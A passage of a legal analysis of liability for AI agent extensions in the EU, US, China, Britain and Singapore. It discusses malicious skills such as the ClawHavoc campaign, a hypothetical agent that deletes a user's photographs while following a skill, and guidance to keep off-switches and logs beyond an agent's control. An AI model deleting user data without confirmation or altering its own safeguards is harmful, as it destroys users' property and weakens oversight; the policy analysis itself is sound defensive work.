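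A consumer would first sue the manufacturer. If there is no identifiable manufacturer, importer or representative in the EU, the consumer can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable, and naming an American publisher with no EU representative does not satisfy the request.

The same rule can apply to an online platform that is not a distributor, but only if consumers can make contracts with traders there and the listing would lead an average consumer to believe that the product came from the platform or from someone under its control. A person uses an app in ChatGPT by typing its name into a conversation with OpenAI's assistant, and could easily believe that the app came from OpenAI. ClawHub's users are probably less likely to make the equivalent assumption, because the page they see has a stranger's screen name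 on it.

A harness maker can also be liable for an extension that someone else made. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for defective components connected to its product within its control, and control includes authorising or consenting to the connection. OpenAI arguably consents when it approves an app. The maker of a harness that accepts any folder from any source can more easily argue that it never consented to a particular extension. If courts read the directive this way, a company could, perversely, reduce its liability by reviewing less.

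Skills written in English may not count as products under the EU directive. Its introductory text classes software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction to an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A skill written in English is also a set of written instructions, but a machine carries it out, with no person there to notice a mistake. I expect many judges would treat skills differently for that reason, but the directive does not mention this difference.

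### Section 230 and agents that act

In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, provides that an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress acted partly because a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because Prodigy moderated its boards. Section 230 removed that penalty for moderating, so an American marketplace can review extensions without becoming liable for harmful ones it misses.

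Section 230 gives American marketplaces broad protection. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it barred a negligence claim against Apple by people who had lost cryptocurrency to Toast Plus, a fake wallet app in the App Store. Section 230 did not bar their claims about Apple's own statements on the store's safety, but those claims failed for other reasons. American courts have also generally applied Section 230 even when a platform had been warned, so a marketplace that ignores a report about a malicious skill may owe the skill's victims nothing. In Europe, ignoring such a report could end the marketplace's protection from liability.

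The law is less clear when an agent acts. A registry that stores a skill is hosting another person's text, which is close to what Congress had in mind when it wrote Section 230. But when an agent reads the skill and deletes a folder, the model has composed the command. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from liability for information they helped create, so the model's developer would have trouble relying on it. A company that supplies the marketplace, the harness and the model, as OpenAI does, might be protected for the marketplace but exposed to liability for the harness and the model.

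Some courts have also narrowed the protection for a platform's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. In 2024 another appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. Other courts have disagreed, but under that reasoning a marketplace that promotes a malicious extension could be more exposed to liability than one that only lists it.

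A consumer whose claim is not barred by Section 230 still needs a legal ground for it. One possible ground is product liability, but American judges disagree about whether software is a product. In 1991 an appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide whose readers became seriously ill, because product liability does not cover ideas. The court suggested that faulty software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case over a chatbot go ahead.

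The new state laws on advanced AI impose few duties on marketplaces. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. New York has passed a similar law. The California act targets catastrophes and gives consumers no right to sue under it, so it would not help someone who had lost a folder. Another California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It does not mention companies that only distribute AI systems.

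NIST is working on standards for AI agents, but its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. The FTC can act against deceptive claims without a new law about agents. For example, it could act if a marketplace advertised that experts had checked every extension when nobody had.

### Ten years of photographs

Suppose a woman installs a free, open-source expense sorter from an open registry. She knows its publisher only by a screen name. While following the sorter's instructions to delete duplicate files, the agent deletes ten years of family photographs. The publisher was careless but meant no harm.

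| Whom she could pursue | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Exempt from the new directive if the sorter is non-commercial; national negligence law still applies | Possible negligence claim, if she can find the publisher |
| The marketplace | Liable only if the directive covers the sorter and the one-month rule applies | Section 230 probably blocks the claim |
| The harness maker | Probably her best claim, if the harness is a commercial product | Possible claim over unsafe design |
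| The model's developer | Possible, if the model was defective | Possible, and Section 230 probably offers little protection |

In Europe, the exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects the marketplace as well as the publisher. The one-month rule makes a platform liable only for products that the directive covers, so if the sorter is exempt, the marketplace can ignore her request for a name. She would be better protected if a business had published the sorter, though a business would also be easier to find and sue.

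IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying free software in exchange for personal data can count as a commercial activity. If the sorter sent its users' shopping habits to an advertiser, the directive could cover the sorter, and the marketplace might then have a month to identify someone in the EU who was responsible.

Her claim against the harness maker would be that the harness itself was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the other products people are likely to use with it. For a harness, those products obviously include extensions, and foreseeable use obviously includes a vague request to tidy up. A court might well find a harness defective if it let an extension delete a whole folder without asking the user to confirm. If she had clicked "allow", the court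 could reduce her compensation. But a contract clause making her solely responsible would not affect a claim under the directive.

OpenClaw's makers might be exempt as non-commercial developers, while OpenAI clearly sells its products. DeepSeek is harder to classify because it gives the harness away but charges for the models that many of its users run.

She also has to prove what happened. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart. Many people would restart the computer as soon as they saw that their photographs were gone. The directive helps somewhat by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses or the product has obviously malfunctioned. But neither measure can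 recover a log that existed only on the woman's own computer.

Even a successful claim may bring in little money. She could recover her financial losses, such as the cost of restoring the files, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The wording on data also seems to exclude files she used partly for work.

In the United States, she could sue the publisher under a placeholder name and ask the court to order the registry or GitHub to reveal the account's details. Those details might lead only to a disposable email address. The federal computer-crime statute allows some victims to sue, but it excludes claims for negligent software design. She could sue under it if the publisher had deleted the photographs deliberately and either her losses reached $5,000 or her case met another of the statute's conditions.

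Her claim against the harness maker would depend partly on the state. Many states do not let people recover purely financial losses through product liability, and it is unclear whether deleted photographs count as damaged property. Open-source licences also usually disclaim all liability, and American law has no general equivalent of the directive's ban on such terms.

### China's rules and its recommendations

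China has issued more documents about agents than the EU or the United States, but many are advisory. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies released a policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. The policy would have regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and use filing, testing and product recalls to control them. For everyday office work, it relies on self-assessment, information reporting and the platforms' own rules. An agent that sorts expenses would probably fall into the second group.

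The policy directly calls for "distribution platforms" to adopt fair rules that define each side's responsibilities, for better security management of extension tools, and for shared warnings about threats. Much of this language is about guiding, encouraging and exploring. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes the policy as requiring developers to detect and block improper behaviour, which makes it sound more like a statute than the translation does. The same article reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

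China's seven national standards for connecting agents are recommendations too, according to *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026), a Russian technology report. They describe how to register an agent and how to suspend, restore or revoke its identity. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organisers issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries at a July conference. If enough developers adopted such codes, a marketplace could use them to recognise a banned agent under a new name.

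Chinese authorities responded quickly to OpenClaw with two sets of guidance, but neither places a legal duty on the registry that lists skills. On 11 March, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which included using skill marketplaces safely, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Eleven days later, two other bodies issued recommendations for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). Both sets of guidance leave it largely to people other than the registry to avoid bad skills.

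China has binding rules for app stores. Its provisions on mobile apps, in force since August 2022, require distribution platforms to register with the authorities, verify publishers' identities and review apps before listing them. The provisions also cover platforms that distribute browser plug-ins and mini-programs. A Chinese marketplace for agent extensions looks similar enough to these that its operator would be unwise to assume it is exempt, although the provisions concern mobile software and DeepSeek's harness runs on desktop computers.

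The rule with the most visible effect on Chinese agents in 2026 concerned humanlike AI services rather than malware. It took effect on 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen began withdrawing user-created agents shortly before that date. Both companies closed the whole category instead of sorting the acceptable agents from the rest. A strict duty on marketplaces elsewhere could likewise lead them to remove harmless extensions.

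Export controls may soon matter as well. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* (Colville) reports that on 16 October two ministries proposed requiring a licence to export agents at the industry's frontier. While the proposal is pending, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical good. DeepSeek would need an answer before offering a powerful agent to foreign users through its planned marketplace.

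### Voluntary codes in Britain and Singapore

The UK's code of practice for app store operators, first published in December 2022, addresses marketplaces more directly than most binding laws do. Under the code, operators should vet apps, give users a way to report malicious ones, and remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious. But the code is voluntary, and because it was written for apps, an operator could argue that it doesn't cover a folder of English instructions.

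Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. It is for organisations that deploy agents and does not set rules for the marketplaces that supply them.

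IMDA's OpenClaw guidance is more specific than most legislation. It counts a skill as trusted if people can inspect its source code, a known publisher maintains it, or there is verifiable evidence of how it was built. It recommends testing whether OpenClaw, when asked to "clean up the folder", shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. It also recommends keeping the off-switch, the logs and the limits on internet access where the agent cannot change them. DeepSeek's replaceable sandbox would need an outside control to meet that standard.

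A voluntary code can still gain legal force, because a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If IMDA's deletion test became common practice, a harness maker that skipped it would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss of the photographs.

### Missing law and unused law

Some apparent gaps in the law are failures of enforcement. The ClawHavoc attackers escaped even though deliberately spreading malware is already a crime in the EU, the United States and China. To catch them, police would have had to find the people behind accounts that may have been stolen. European regulators can already ask whether a registry accepts reports from everyone and acts on them, and whether a commercial store checks its traders' identities. A few investigators who understood agent registries would achieve more than a new law that repeated these duties.

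Other questions need court rulings more than new legislation. Judges can decide whether a skill is software or information, and whether approving an extension means consenting to its connection. Until they do, companies will have to guess how the law applies to them.

The AI Act's recall duty will cover only high-risk systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act will probably not cover open registries. No rule described here clearly requires a harness to check for recalled extensions, so a marketplace could fully comply with a removal order while thousands of installed copies kept running.

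Compensation for harm from free extensions is another gap, and in Europe it is partly deliberate. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software so that volunteers don't face ruinous claims over software they gave away. That is a good reason to protect volunteers, but a weaker reason to deny an injured user a claim against any business that profited from the installation. The directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for some victims who have nobody to sue, preferably without using public money, but it does not require them to.

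The most serious gap in United States law is that it protects a marketplace that receives a clear report of a malicious extension, leaves it available and lets more people install it. This is much harder to justify than protecting a marketplace that did not know the extension was malicious, for which there is a reasonable case. The EU has already removed protection for marketplaces that ignore such reports without requiring them to inspect every upload, and Congress could do the same.
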